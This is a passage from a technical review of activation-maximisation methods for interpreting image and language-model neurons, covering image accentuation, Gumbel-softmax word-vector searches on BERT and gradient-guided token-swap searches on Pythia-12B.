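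This supports the naturalness of accentuated pictures, but it is weaker evidence about the photograph under study. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that an accentuated picture can score well because the network processes it along routes that other photographs use. The picture may then excite the feature for a reason that was absent from the original, which is the "teller" problem in image form. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the processing closer to the original's but makes the visible change smaller.

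They also tested whether the pictures help people, with about 98 participants in each of three conditions. For each of 50 neurons, the researchers chose a crop that excited the neuron strongly but that the network represented very differently from the crop that excited the neuron most. Participants then had to say which of two similar crops would excite the neuron.

| Explanation shown | Mean accuracy | Neurons for which it did best |
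|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| The neuron's favourite crop | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated crop | 58.4% | 22 |

Accentuation led by 2.5 points in a test that focused on cases the favourite crop was likely to explain badly. The paper gives a p-value of 0.021 without stating which two conditions it compares. Its standard errors are about 5 points, as expected from 98 people answering a single question, so they probably describe one neuron rather than the average over 50. The result slightly favours local explanations, though for 17 neurons participants did best with no explanation.

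### Reference images and other work since 2024

Most recent work has tried to make global pictures more natural. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start from a random image and adjust it until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. To match the distributions, they sort both sets of activations, pair them by rank and reduce the squared differences. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the patches that excite it most, and a weighting by relevance keeps out details such as the grass behind a bird.

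The pictures are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to text, named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet50's classes, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. A study with 58 people also favoured VITAL. The advantage is smaller for inner neurons. In about 56% of comparisons, VITAL's picture excited the neuron more than a photograph from the 50 that activate it most, compared with 26% for MACO. Görgün and colleagues report that complex scenes and fine detail remain difficult.

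VITAL does not explain a particular photograph, because its references show what usually excites the neuron. Using the photograph as the only reference would produce a picture that resembles it, without optimising that picture to excite the feature more. A single reference may also work poorly, since CLIP's accuracy fell to 57.6% with five references, the fewest tested.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to searching for a single best image in the first place. The strongest image may be untypical of the images that excite a feature, and its appearance reflects the constraints as well as the feature. They instead draw samples from

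$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets how much the feature counts. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, stands in for $p$. In a pilot study, four people scored sets of these images at 2.92 out of 4 on average for how clear their shared meaning was, against 1.92 for MACO.

Their argument applies directly to text. For spans of a fixed length, the objective $f - \lambda C$ picks the most probable span under

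$$q(z)\propto P(z\mid p,s)\,e^{\beta f(p,z,s)},\qquad \beta=\frac{m+r}{\lambda}.$$

In the "bank" example, the span and suffix together have five words. At $\lambda = 3$, where the search returned only "bank", "bank" is about 2.7 times as probable as "teller" under $q$, using the same invented numbers. A researcher who drew twenty samples would probably see both words if either was at all common among them, and would not have to guess the right $\lambda$.

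Some other methods are only partly local. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a search that selects the neurons that contributed to a prediction and maximises their summed activation, but the objective has no term that keeps the result near a given photograph.

Neuroscientists have also used accentuation. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes altering photographs so that a model of a real neuron predicts specified levels of activity, then testing whether the neuron reaches them. A similar graded series of texts could show which words raise a feature's activation slightly as well as which word raises it most.

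### Why the search is easier with pixels

In symbols, the step that Erhan and colleagues repeated is

$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets it out, where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient gives the best direction for a very small change, and an image can change by a very small amount anywhere. If a step overshoots, the search can take a smaller one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers to adjust, and one gradient calculation covers them all.

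A sentence has no such small changes. The gradient at "bank" does exist, and it predicts that replacing "bank" with "teller" will change the activation by roughly

$$(e_{\text{teller}}-e_{\text{bank}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{\text{bank}}},$$

where $e$ is the list of numbers that the model stores for a word. But the prediction is reliable only for short distances, and "teller" may be a long way off. The search can't go halfway and check, unless it accepts a list of numbers that may correspond to no word.

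The ease of changing pixels also makes image results deceptive. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient at each has an average size of 0.05. Moving every value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the activation would increase it by about 7.5 if the response were linear, and nobody would see the difference. By contrast, a reader can see a replaced word and look up its meaning. Zhou and colleagues point out that images lack such discrete units and are harder to put into words.

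### What carries over to text

The distance term can also be used for text, measured between activations in an early layer over the span and the suffix. This is better than counting changed tokens, which can't rank replacements for a single word, because it could distinguish a replacement that the model treats much like "bank" from one that it treats quite differently. The layer should come before the feature's own layer, as it did in the human test, or the penalty will directly oppose the increase that the search is meant to find. It is unclear whether early layers of a language model measure similarity of meaning well enough, since they may mostly reflect which tokens are present.

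Fixing the surrounding words is a stricter constraint than any in accentuation, which lets every pixel change and hides some of the changes afterwards. Gu and colleagues come closer to this constraint by editing only the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four patches.

For text, the downward search is the closest equivalent to the mask. It tests whether the original response depended on the freed word.

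The wave description has no obvious counterpart in text, where the fluency penalty has to rule out noise. Random crops don't transfer well either. An iguana is still recognisable when a crop removes half of it, but cutting "to deposit the cheque" from the sentence can change what "bank" means.

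## Optimising word vectors for BERT's neurons

A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, called its word vector. A search over text can follow the gradient in small steps if it can also use vectors that belong to no word. It can put such a vector in the free position and adjust it as Erhan and colleagues adjusted pixels. At the end, the search has to turn the vector back into a word, and most attempts between 2018 and 2023 went wrong at this step.

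### From a word to a blend of words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared four versions of this idea. The simplest one optimises the word vectors directly and then takes the nearest real word to each. Nothing keeps the vectors near words, and they ended up far away: the average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.24. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

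The other versions optimise a weight for every word in the vocabulary. If $e_v$ is the vector of word $v$, the model receives the blend

$$\bar e=\sum_v w_v\,e_v .$$

An ordinary word has a weight of 1 on its own vector and 0 on all the others. Without limits, the weights can become very large or negative, producing inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, but the best blend may still combine many words.

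The Gumbel-softmax relaxation pushes the blend towards a single word. For one free position it works as follows.

1. Give each word a score $x_v$, and use a softmax to turn the scores into probabilities $p_v$.
2. For each word, draw a random number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $g_v=-\log(-\log u_v)$.
3. Add the noise to $\log p_v$, divide by a temperature $\tau$, and apply a softmax again:

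$$w_v=\frac{\exp\bigl((\log p_v+g_v)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_u \exp\bigl((\log p_u+g_u)/\tau\bigr)} .$$

4. Run the model on the blend, measure the activation, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.
5. Lower the temperature slightly, draw new noise and repeat. At the end, keep the word with the highest score.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) explains that, with this noise, the word with the largest weight is a random draw from the probabilities $p_v$. As the temperature approaches 0, the blend becomes that one word. At very high temperatures, all words get nearly equal weight.

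Suppose only three words could fill the gap in "She walked to the ___", with probabilities of 0.5 for "bank", 0.3 for "teller" and 0.2 for "place". Suppose also that the random noise values for these words are 0.2, 1.3 and −0.4, respectively.

| Temperature | "bank" | "teller" | "place" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 99.7% | almost 0 |

"Teller" wins this draw, although "bank" is more probable and would win half of all draws. The temperature is a compromise. *HQ-VAE* (2024), a paper on representing data with discrete codes, explains that low temperatures make the gradient vary widely from draw to draw, while high ones produce blends unlike any real choice. The usual solution is to start with a high temperature and lower it slowly. In that paper's experiments, lowering it too fast made the results worse.

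### Five free words in a small caption model

Poerner and colleagues tested the four versions on a network trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. Poerner and colleagues optimised five-word inputs for 160 randomly chosen output neurons and compared the resulting activations with the highest activations from five-word sequences in a corpus. They also tested groups of neurons in an inner layer, because a single neuron there reaches its maximum activation too easily to make a good test.

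Only the Gumbel-softmax version beat corpus search, and it did so in both halves of the network and both layers (p < 0.001 each time). In these examples, the unusual spellings come from the network's vocabulary.

| Neuron | Best corpus text | Activation | Optimised text | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "umbrella" | "a woman sitting under an" | 13.28 | "campbell lawn raincoat under an" | 17.54 |
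| Predicts "race" | "finish line at a horse" | 9.45 | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" | 13.32 |
| Visual output, no. 315 | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" | 48.44 | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" | 64.46 |

The "race" neuron shows what corpus search can miss. Its best corpus text mentions only horses, while the optimised text includes motorcycles as well.

Poerner and colleagues also noticed that the optimised texts for the visual half rarely contain words such as "a" and "and", and concluded that this half seems to ignore them. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a search with only five places to fill will leave out a word that contributes something if another would contribute more. Deleting "and" from the corpus text and measuring the change would be a more direct test.

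All five words were free, so these results are global. They show that the relaxation can work on a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time.

### One free word in a BERT sentence

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried the same relaxation on BERT, with much less success. They began each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the chosen neuron, so a search that could change the words freely should have been able to raise the activation further. But they could not consistently reach even the starting activation. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned to gibberish. When they also let the search change BERT's start and end markers, it failed completely.

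To find out why the search was failing, Bäuerle and Wexler simplified the problem by optimising only one word and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. This is context-conditioned activation maximisation with a one-token span, except that it has no fluency penalty. It is therefore a closer precedent for the method than Bloom's 2025 suggestion, although Bäuerle and Wexler were trying to diagnose the search rather than explain BERT's response to the sentence. The one-word runs succeeded more often than the whole-sentence runs, but still sometimes failed.

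In one failed search, the choice narrowed to three word fragments, "pile", "gas" and "gles", as the temperature fell. None of them activated the neuron strongly. Bäuerle and Wexler then tried every word in BERT's vocabulary in the same place. The word "hands" activated the neuron most strongly, though the search had given it very little weight. None of the heavily weighted fragments was among the top words.

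The full check gives the exact answer for that neuron and that sentence. The paper doesn't report whether "hands" also comes first in a different sentence, which would have shown how much the result depended on the fixed words.

### How the search loses a good word

The gradient for a word's score shows how this can happen. Let $s_v=e_v^{\top}\,\partial f/\partial\bar e$ be the slope of the activation in the direction of word $v$, measured at the current blend. Then

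$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}=\frac{w_v}{\tau}\Bigl(s_v-\sum_u w_u s_u\Bigr).$$

The term in brackets compares the effect of adding a little of word $v$ to the blend with the average effect over the blend. The score for "hands" could therefore fall even if the word alone would activate the neuron strongly, because adding it to an early blend of thousands of words might make the blend slightly worse.

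The factor $w_v/\tau$ then makes it hard for a word to regain lost weight. In the three-word example, the weight of "place" falls from 7% at a temperature of 1 to less than a billionth at 0.1, so for the same bracketed term, its adjustment becomes about ten million times smaller. New noise can restore a word's weight, but if all 30,522 words in BERT's vocabulary were equally likely, each would get the largest weight in only about one in 30,000 draws. Bäuerle and Wexler mention the temperature when they explain the relaxation, but not the noise. If their code also omitted the noise, a word that had lost its weight would have been very unlikely to regain it.

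Bäuerle and Wexler offer a second explanation, which concerns the neurons. They took a neuron that responded strongly to "for" and measured its activation for the words whose vectors were most similar to that of "for". None of these words was among the thirty that activated the neuron most. The gradient would do little to guide a search towards such a narrow peak, even from nearby.

A blend's activation can therefore be misleading. In the successful run, Bäuerle and Wexler plotted the blend's activation alongside that of its top-ranked real tokens. The blend's activation was higher at first, but the gap narrowed as the temperature fell. The blend had this early advantage because it was a mixture that no sentence could contain. Lowering the temperature removed the advantage but did not necessarily lead to a word with a high activation.

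The same method worked much better when the target was a whole layer. Bäuerle and Wexler saved all of a layer's activations for a sentence, then started from random words and searched for an input that reproduced them. They recovered most of the sentence from early layers and less from later ones, where "duties" sometimes came back as "interests" and "sites" as "venues". They also shifted the saved activations for a pronoun towards the opposite gender, and in one reconstruction another word changed with it, from "her" to "his". These results weren't fully reproducible, but they suggest that the relaxation itself was not broken. A layer gives the search hundreds of numbers to match at each position, whereas a single neuron gives it one number for the entire sentence.

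### One free vector between BERT's markers

Baeumel and colleagues took the opposite approach, which they call feature textualisation. They kept the vector that gradient optimisation produced, even if it didn't correspond to a word. They argued that a method that must end at a word can't find a neuron's best input if that input lies between words or outside the region that words occupy.

The search adjusted 30,522 weights, one per word, at the single free position between BERT's markers. The weights did not have to be positive or add up to 1. The search ran for 5,000 steps per neuron. Baeumel and colleagues sampled 77 of the 768 neurons in each of BERT's twelve layers, 924 in all, and measured each neuron's activation at the free position. They compared each optimised vector with the real word that activated the neuron most.

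| Mean over 924 neurons | Optimised vector | Best real word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |

The best word produced about 3% of the optimised vector's activation. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word vectors, so their length does not explain a 33-fold difference. The gap narrowed a little in higher layers, where the optimised vectors produced lower activations and the words produced about the same activations as in lower layers.

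Baeumel and colleagues show how small a similarity of 0.124 is by comparing it with the similarities between "sofa" and other words, which are 0.67 for "couch", 0.33 for "pillows" and 0.15 for "unit". About half of the vocabulary has a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 with "sofa". Chance alone could produce a figure like 0.124. If 30,522 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions were compared with another random direction, the nearest would have a similarity of about 0.14. BERT's word vectors do not point in random directions, so this comparison is only rough, but it gives no reason to think the nearest word is meaningful.

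The nearest word was also a poor guide to the neuron's behaviour. Labelling each neuron with its nearest word would have missed the most activating word for 99.7% of the neurons.

### Recovering a word from 250 neurons

Baeumel and colleagues then asked how many neurons it takes to encode a word. For each of 100 words, they found the neurons that responded most and optimised a vector to raise that group's average activation. They chose the groups either by raw activation or by relative selection, which divided each activation by the highest that any word produced in that neuron, so that neurons with generally high activations did not dominate.

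| Neurons in the group | Target word is nearest (raw) | Target word is nearest (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

With 250 neurons and relative selection, the target was the word nearest to the optimised vector in 67% of cases. For "crowd", the next nearest words were "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". The gap in activation also shrank. With 450 neurons, the optimised vector activated the group only 1.7 times as much as the target word did.

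Baeumel and colleagues concede that this may seem circular, since they used the word to choose the neurons and then used the neurons to find the word. They ran the experiment partly to check that the method can produce a word-like result when one is appropriate. It is useful as a check because it shows that the failure with single neurons was not simply due to a faulty optimiser.

This result is much weaker evidence for their suggestion that BERT encodes words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons. A large enough set of measurements that depend on a word may identify it, whether or not the network uses that set as a unit. They also conjecture that when the method failed completely, the group of neurons did not encode the word. If every success is taken to show that a group encodes the word, and every failure that it does not, no result could count against the method.

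### Do the neurons not encode words, or did the vectors leave the vocabulary?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude from the single-neuron results that individual neurons in BERT do not encode words. They think a word is unlikely to describe a neuron faithfully when even the best word produces only 3% of the possible activation.

But they acknowledge that the optimised vectors could instead be adversarial inputs, the equivalent of the high-frequency noise that unconstrained searches produce for images. When they plotted the vectors and the vocabulary together, the two occupied separate regions. BERT never receives vectors from the region where the search ended up, so an activation of 42.5 there is weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on text.

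The gap in activation can't decide between these explanations. A neuron that gave 1.28 for one word and 0 for every other word would be an excellent word detector, yet an unconstrained search might still find a vector that gave 42.5. Some gap is also to be expected from geometry. If a feature's activation were simply $\phi^{\top}e$, the best vector of a given length would point along $\phi$, and a word's share of that maximum would be

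$$\frac{\lVert e_{\text{word}}\rVert}{\lVert e^{*}\rVert}\cos\theta\approx\frac{16.9}{21.8}\times0.124\approx 0.10,$$

where $e^{*}$ is the optimised vector and $\theta$ is the angle between the two. So even a very simple feature could leave the best word at about 10% of the maximum. BERT's neurons are not linear in this way, which may account for the rest of the fall to 3%.

How selective a neuron is among real words would be better evidence, and Bäuerle and Wexler's "for" neuron appears to be quite selective. One neuron in one sentence, chosen as an illustration, doesn't show that neurons generally encode words, but it fits poorly with the claim that neurons are not particularly sensitive to words. On balance, the vectors seem to be largely artefacts, and what single neurons encode remains open.

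Baeumel and colleagues propose adding a penalty that pulls the vectors towards words, and report early signs that this makes them more word-like. This may not be enough, because a vector can lie closest to one word and have an effect unrelated to it. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained short sequences of vectors to make GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, perform a classification task, while also pulling the vectors towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. For judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest words matched the unrelated text almost perfectly (98.1% by a standard measure of overlap).

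Khashabi and colleagues deliberately looked for such vectors, so their result does not show how often an ordinary search would find them. The vectors were also hard to find for very short texts, and at four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%. Even so, it is safer to put the nearest word back into the sentence and measure the activation again.

These experiments are also limited in what they show about a word in a sentence, because Baeumel and colleagues leave to future work whether their findings hold for longer inputs, in which other words supply context. A neuron that responds to "bank" only when a cheque is mentioned would appear not to respond to "bank" in their test.

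### After BERT

Later researchers mostly stopped optimising vectors. Thompson and colleagues cite the failure on BERT as a reason to search directly over tokens, though they acknowledge that newer work on adversarial attacks may be solving the problem of converting vectors back into words. The four methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 all used real tokens throughout.

Baeumel and colleagues' 3% figure is for single neurons in a 2018 model. It may not hold for newer targets such as sparse autoencoder latents, which researchers train hoping that each will respond to one thing.

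For a single free word, neither relaxation nor token search is necessary, because all 30,522 words in BERT's vocabulary can be tried with one run of the model each. This takes only about twice as much computation as 5,000 gradient steps, since each gradient step takes roughly as much as three ordinary runs.

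## Swapping tokens to excite a neuron in Pythia-12B

Trying every token in the vocabulary works for one free word but not for twelve. Thompson and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to decide which tokens to try, and measured every activation on real tokens.

### Estimating what a swap will do

A model finds a token's word vector by looking it up in a table $W$ with one row per token. The lookup has no gradient, but we can get the same row differentiably by multiplying $W$ by a one-hot vector $x$, which has a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. Let $g=\partial f/\partial x$ be the gradient of the activation $f$ at one position. Each entry of $g$ shows how fast the activation would rise if we added a little of that entry's token to the input at that position.

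Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ subtracts 1 from $a$'s entry in $x$ and adds 1 to $b$'s. If the activation changed in a straight line, the swap would change it by

$$f(u_b)-f(u_a)\approx g_b-g_a ,$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the one-hot vectors of the two tokens and the rest of the text stays the same. This is the earlier estimate for "bank" and "teller" in a different form, because $g_b$ is $b$'s word vector multiplied by the gradient at the current word vector.

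*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) derived the estimate for a classifier that read news stories letter by letter. In one story, changing the "d" in "mood" to "P" took the classifier from 57% confidence that the story was world news to 95% confidence that it was about science and technology. The search chooses a swap using one ordinary run and one gradient calculation, which gives an estimate for every possible swap. Testing every swap directly would take a run for each, or about 600,000 runs for a twelve-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000.

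The estimates can be wrong, as the "bank" sentence illustrates. The gradient entries below and the activations used for the last column are invented.

| Word in place of "bank" | Gradient entry | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" (no swap) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "vault" | 2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| "teller" | 1.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| "office" | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| "place" | −0.9 | −1.3 | −2.5 |

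If the search relied only on the estimate, it would choose "vault" and lower the activation. Running the model on the two words with the highest estimates would find "teller". Cardoso and colleagues found that the estimate is also noisy in practice on Gemma 2.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) describes a search that makes the estimate less dependent on the current token. The search puts several random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each one, and averages the estimates. Thompson and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement to their method.

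### The greedy coordinate gradient loop

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the estimate to shortlist the $k$ most promising tokens for one position, then ran the model with each and kept the best. Greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to attack language models, spreads the tests over all the positions.

1. Start with any text of the chosen length and compute the gradient at every position.
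2. For each position, list the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Make a batch of candidates. Each one copies the current text and replaces one randomly chosen token with a random entry from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every candidate.
5. Make the best candidate the current text and return to step 1.

The search is greedy because it takes the best immediate result, even if another candidate would have led to a higher activation after later swaps. It has to recompute the gradient after each swap because the earlier estimates were calculated for the previous text.

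### Eight texts instead of one

This loop uses one fluency weight and produces one text. Thompson and colleagues' Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation extends it to a population of eight texts, where each place in the population has its own fluency weight $\lambda$. The weights run from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. With a population of one and a weight of 0, the method is the same as greedy coordinate gradient.

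In each iteration, every text produces 32 children by single-token swaps, and all 256 children compete for all eight places. A child of a fluent text can therefore win the place that puts the most weight on activation, and one child can win several places. Of the two texts compared earlier for the "example" neuron, the garbled one wins at weights below about 0.66. If these were the only candidates, the garbled one would take the three places with the lowest weights (0.1, 0.19 and 0.37), and the readable one would take the other five. When Thompson and colleagues let each child win only one place, the results were substantially worse.

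As the paper lists the steps, the parents don't compete with their children, so the population can lose a good text.

Populations tend to get stuck, so the search restarts every 30 iterations. It picks a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best at that weight, and deletes the other seven. This range favours fluent texts. For example, the readable text would beat the garbled one at any weight within it. The results are much worse right after a restart, but within ten iterations they are typically better than before at every level of fluency.

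Fluency is harder to estimate than activation because a token can be surprising after the words before it and also affects how surprising the later words are. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* points out that the gradient of the text's log-probability reflects only the effect on later words. Its method calculates the token's own probability exactly, which takes one run of the model for the whole vocabulary. Thompson and colleagues instead used the gradient of the full objective. They thought handling fluency separately would probably be more reliable, but it would have added another setting to tune.

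### What a run costs and what it produces

Each run started from twelve random tokens and lasted 300 iterations, which took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. It tested 76,800 candidates, about an eighth of the number of swaps available from a single twelve-token text. Each text had 6,144 shortlisted swaps (512 tokens for each position), and an iteration tried only 32 of them, so chance has a large effect on the result.

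Thompson and colleagues did not tune these settings systematically. In their rough experience, the method converged faster with shorter lists but produced much less fluent text. They suggest starting with short lists and lengthening them during the run.

The search produces a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, of texts for which it found no alternative that was more fluent and also activated the neuron more strongly. These four texts come from the curve for neuron 5 in layer 27.

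| Text | Activation | Perplexity (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." | −0.11 | 25 |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.27 | 29 |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m" | 3.02 | 62 |
| "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 4.52 | 1,204 |

Replacing the full stop with "m" raises the activation by 2.38 and hardly affects fluency. Replacing "best" with "surprise" raises it by another 0.75. Neighbouring texts on the curve are often this similar, so the search produces some comparisons in which only one word changes, although the method doesn't require them.

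The "m" is presumably the start of a longer word. Other texts in the paper similarly end in "un" and "Chap". The fluency penalty allows such endings because nothing follows them. With a fixed suffix, the penalty would discourage them, since the suffix's first words would be improbable after an unfinished word.

Thompson and colleagues also used the method on the model's output, searching for texts after which "dog" would be the most likely next token. They rejected any text containing the letters "dog", because the search otherwise often repeated the word. One text ended in "quickly startle a", but "dog" was not the most likely next token. Changing "a" to "your" made it the most likely and raised the perplexity from 72 to 91.

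### Sixty searches for one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran the search sixty times on L10.N5, their label for the "example" neuron (neuron 5 in layer 10). Besides the ordinary triggers, the search found misspellings and combinations of phrases.

| Trigger | How it appears in the text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Misspelling | "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
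| Combination | "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Combination | "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| Ordinary word in a garbled text | "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple" and to "example" with a line break in the middle. Not all the odd triggers need garbled surroundings, since the text with "ie example, if" has about the average cross-entropy for a twelve-token slice of the Pile.

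The strongest text in the table contains only a plain "example,", though it is still plausible that combined triggers set off several detectors. The readable and garbled texts compared earlier both end in "so for example", but their activations are 7.34 and 10.13, so the difference of 2.79 must come from the text before those three words. Global search doesn't show which of the earlier words matter, because it changes many of them at once. Adding "i.e." to an otherwise unchanged sentence would test the combination idea more cleanly.

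For comparison, they searched 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages that activated the neuron most. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimised texts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the corpus passages did, and the gap was larger for less fluent text. This is good evidence that a corpus search of that size misses the neuron's strongest triggers, even among fairly ordinary text.

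A single run is much less reliable than all sixty together. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5. Activations below 5 are not specific to examples, so a researcher who saw only the weakest run could easily have missed the neuron's connection with examples. Sixty runs at 200 seconds each take three hours and twenty minutes.

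Higher activations don't always make a neuron easier to understand. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the search again found texts with higher activations than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6. But the texts with the highest activations had no common theme. They included words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

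### Random directions and the fluency limit

To test the search on more than a few neurons, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers. For a direction $v$, they maximised

$$a(t)=\left(\frac{h(t)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{\top}v ,$$

where $h(t)$ is the list of activations, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations that put its entries on a common scale. They compared Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile and with 1,024 texts of random tokens. Because some directions are easier to reach than others, they expressed each result as its distance from the average random text, measured in standard deviations of the random texts.

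Without a limit on fluency, the optimised texts reached the highest activations. When their cross-entropy had to be below 6, corpus search did slightly better, though the results were broadly similar. The extra effort of optimisation may therefore add little to a global account based on ordinary text.

When the prefix and suffix are fixed, a token search can construct alternatives that a corpus search may not find. A corpus of 100 million tokens probably doesn't contain "She walked to the … to deposit the cheque" even once, let alone with hundreds of different words in the gap.

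The optimised texts reached lower values in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The test measures how far the search can push the model's activations. It provides little evidence about interpretability, because a random direction need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Testing one position at a time

The token-by-token test that Thompson and colleagues used is already a small local test, and it needs no search. For each position $i$ in a text $t$, the gradient estimates supply the 32 replacement tokens, $S_i$. If $t_{i\to v}$ is the text with token $v$ at position $i$, the two drops that the test records are

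$$D_i^{\text{worst}}=f(t)-\min_{v\in S_i}f(t_{i\to v}),\qquad
D_i^{\text{best}}=f(t)-\max_{v\in S_i}f(t_{i\to v}).$$

If the replacements for "bank" were "teller", "office" and "place", the largest drop in activation would be 2.5, with "place", and the smallest would be −1.5, with "teller", which raises the activation. The test is therefore context-conditioned activation maximisation with a one-token span, a shortlist instead of the whole vocabulary, and no fluency penalty. A twelve-token text requires 384 runs, or about a second at the speed of the searches above.

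The gradient method selects replacement tokens that are predicted to raise the activation. Even the worst of the 32 was therefore a promising candidate, and a neutral word might cause a larger drop. A large drop with the best replacement is more convincing, because it means that all 32 lowered the activation by at least that much.

Thompson and colleagues' search had already kept the swaps that helped, so few single replacements should raise the activation further in the texts they tested, though many might in a sentence that a person wrote. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), which ranks tokens by their influence on several models, reports that natural prompts depend on punctuation and nouns in much the same way as optimised ones. This finding is a little reassuring, but it concerns broad kinds of token rather than the effect of a particular swap on a feature.

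### Words made of two tokens

A word made of two tokens can trap the search. In this invented example, the sentence is "She asked the cashier about a loan", and the tokeniser splits "cashier" into "cash" and "ier" and "banker" into "bank" and "er".

| Word in the gap | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cashier" | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
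| "bankier" | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| "casher" | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| "banker" | 8.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

At $\lambda=1$, "banker" is clearly the best word, but the search can reach it only through "bankier" or "casher". Both score worse than "cashier", so the search stops at "cashier". At $\lambda=0.1$, "bankier" scores better than "cashier", and "banker" is then one swap away.

A population with several fluency weights can sometimes escape because the place with a low weight keeps "bankier", and its child "banker" then takes the places with higher weights. This works only if the half-changed word raises the activation enough to survive. If exciting the feature requires both halves, neither a high nor a low weight helps.

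Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens. Two of them, Thompson and Sklar, later added both operations and a swap that takes the new token from the model's own predictions, according to Cardoso and colleagues. These swaps favour tokens that fit the preceding words, but each still changes only one token. *ContextBench* also describes this problem and uses a second language model to propose larger rewrites.

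### Editing only some positions

The loop needs little change to keep part of a text fixed. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reproduces greedy coordinate gradient with a "modifiable subset" of positions. The search shortlists replacement tokens only for positions in that subset, so the rest of the text stays the same in every candidate. For context-conditioned activation maximisation, the subset is the free span.

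A shorter span also makes the search more thorough. With three free tokens and 512 candidates for each, there are 1,536 shortlisted swaps instead of 6,144, so 32 children cover about 2% of them per iteration instead of 0.5%. The search can start from the original words because Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation accepts starting texts from the user. The basic loop only swaps tokens, so the span keeps its original length.

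Shin and colleagues had already used this kind of search in 2020 to target a model's output. They placed a few free tokens between a film review and a blank, kept the review and the blank fixed, and searched for tokens that would make BERT or RoBERTa, a related model, fill the blank with a word matching the reviewer's opinion. With the resulting tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with their handwritten template. But the same tokens had to work for every review, so they don't explain the model's response to any one of them.

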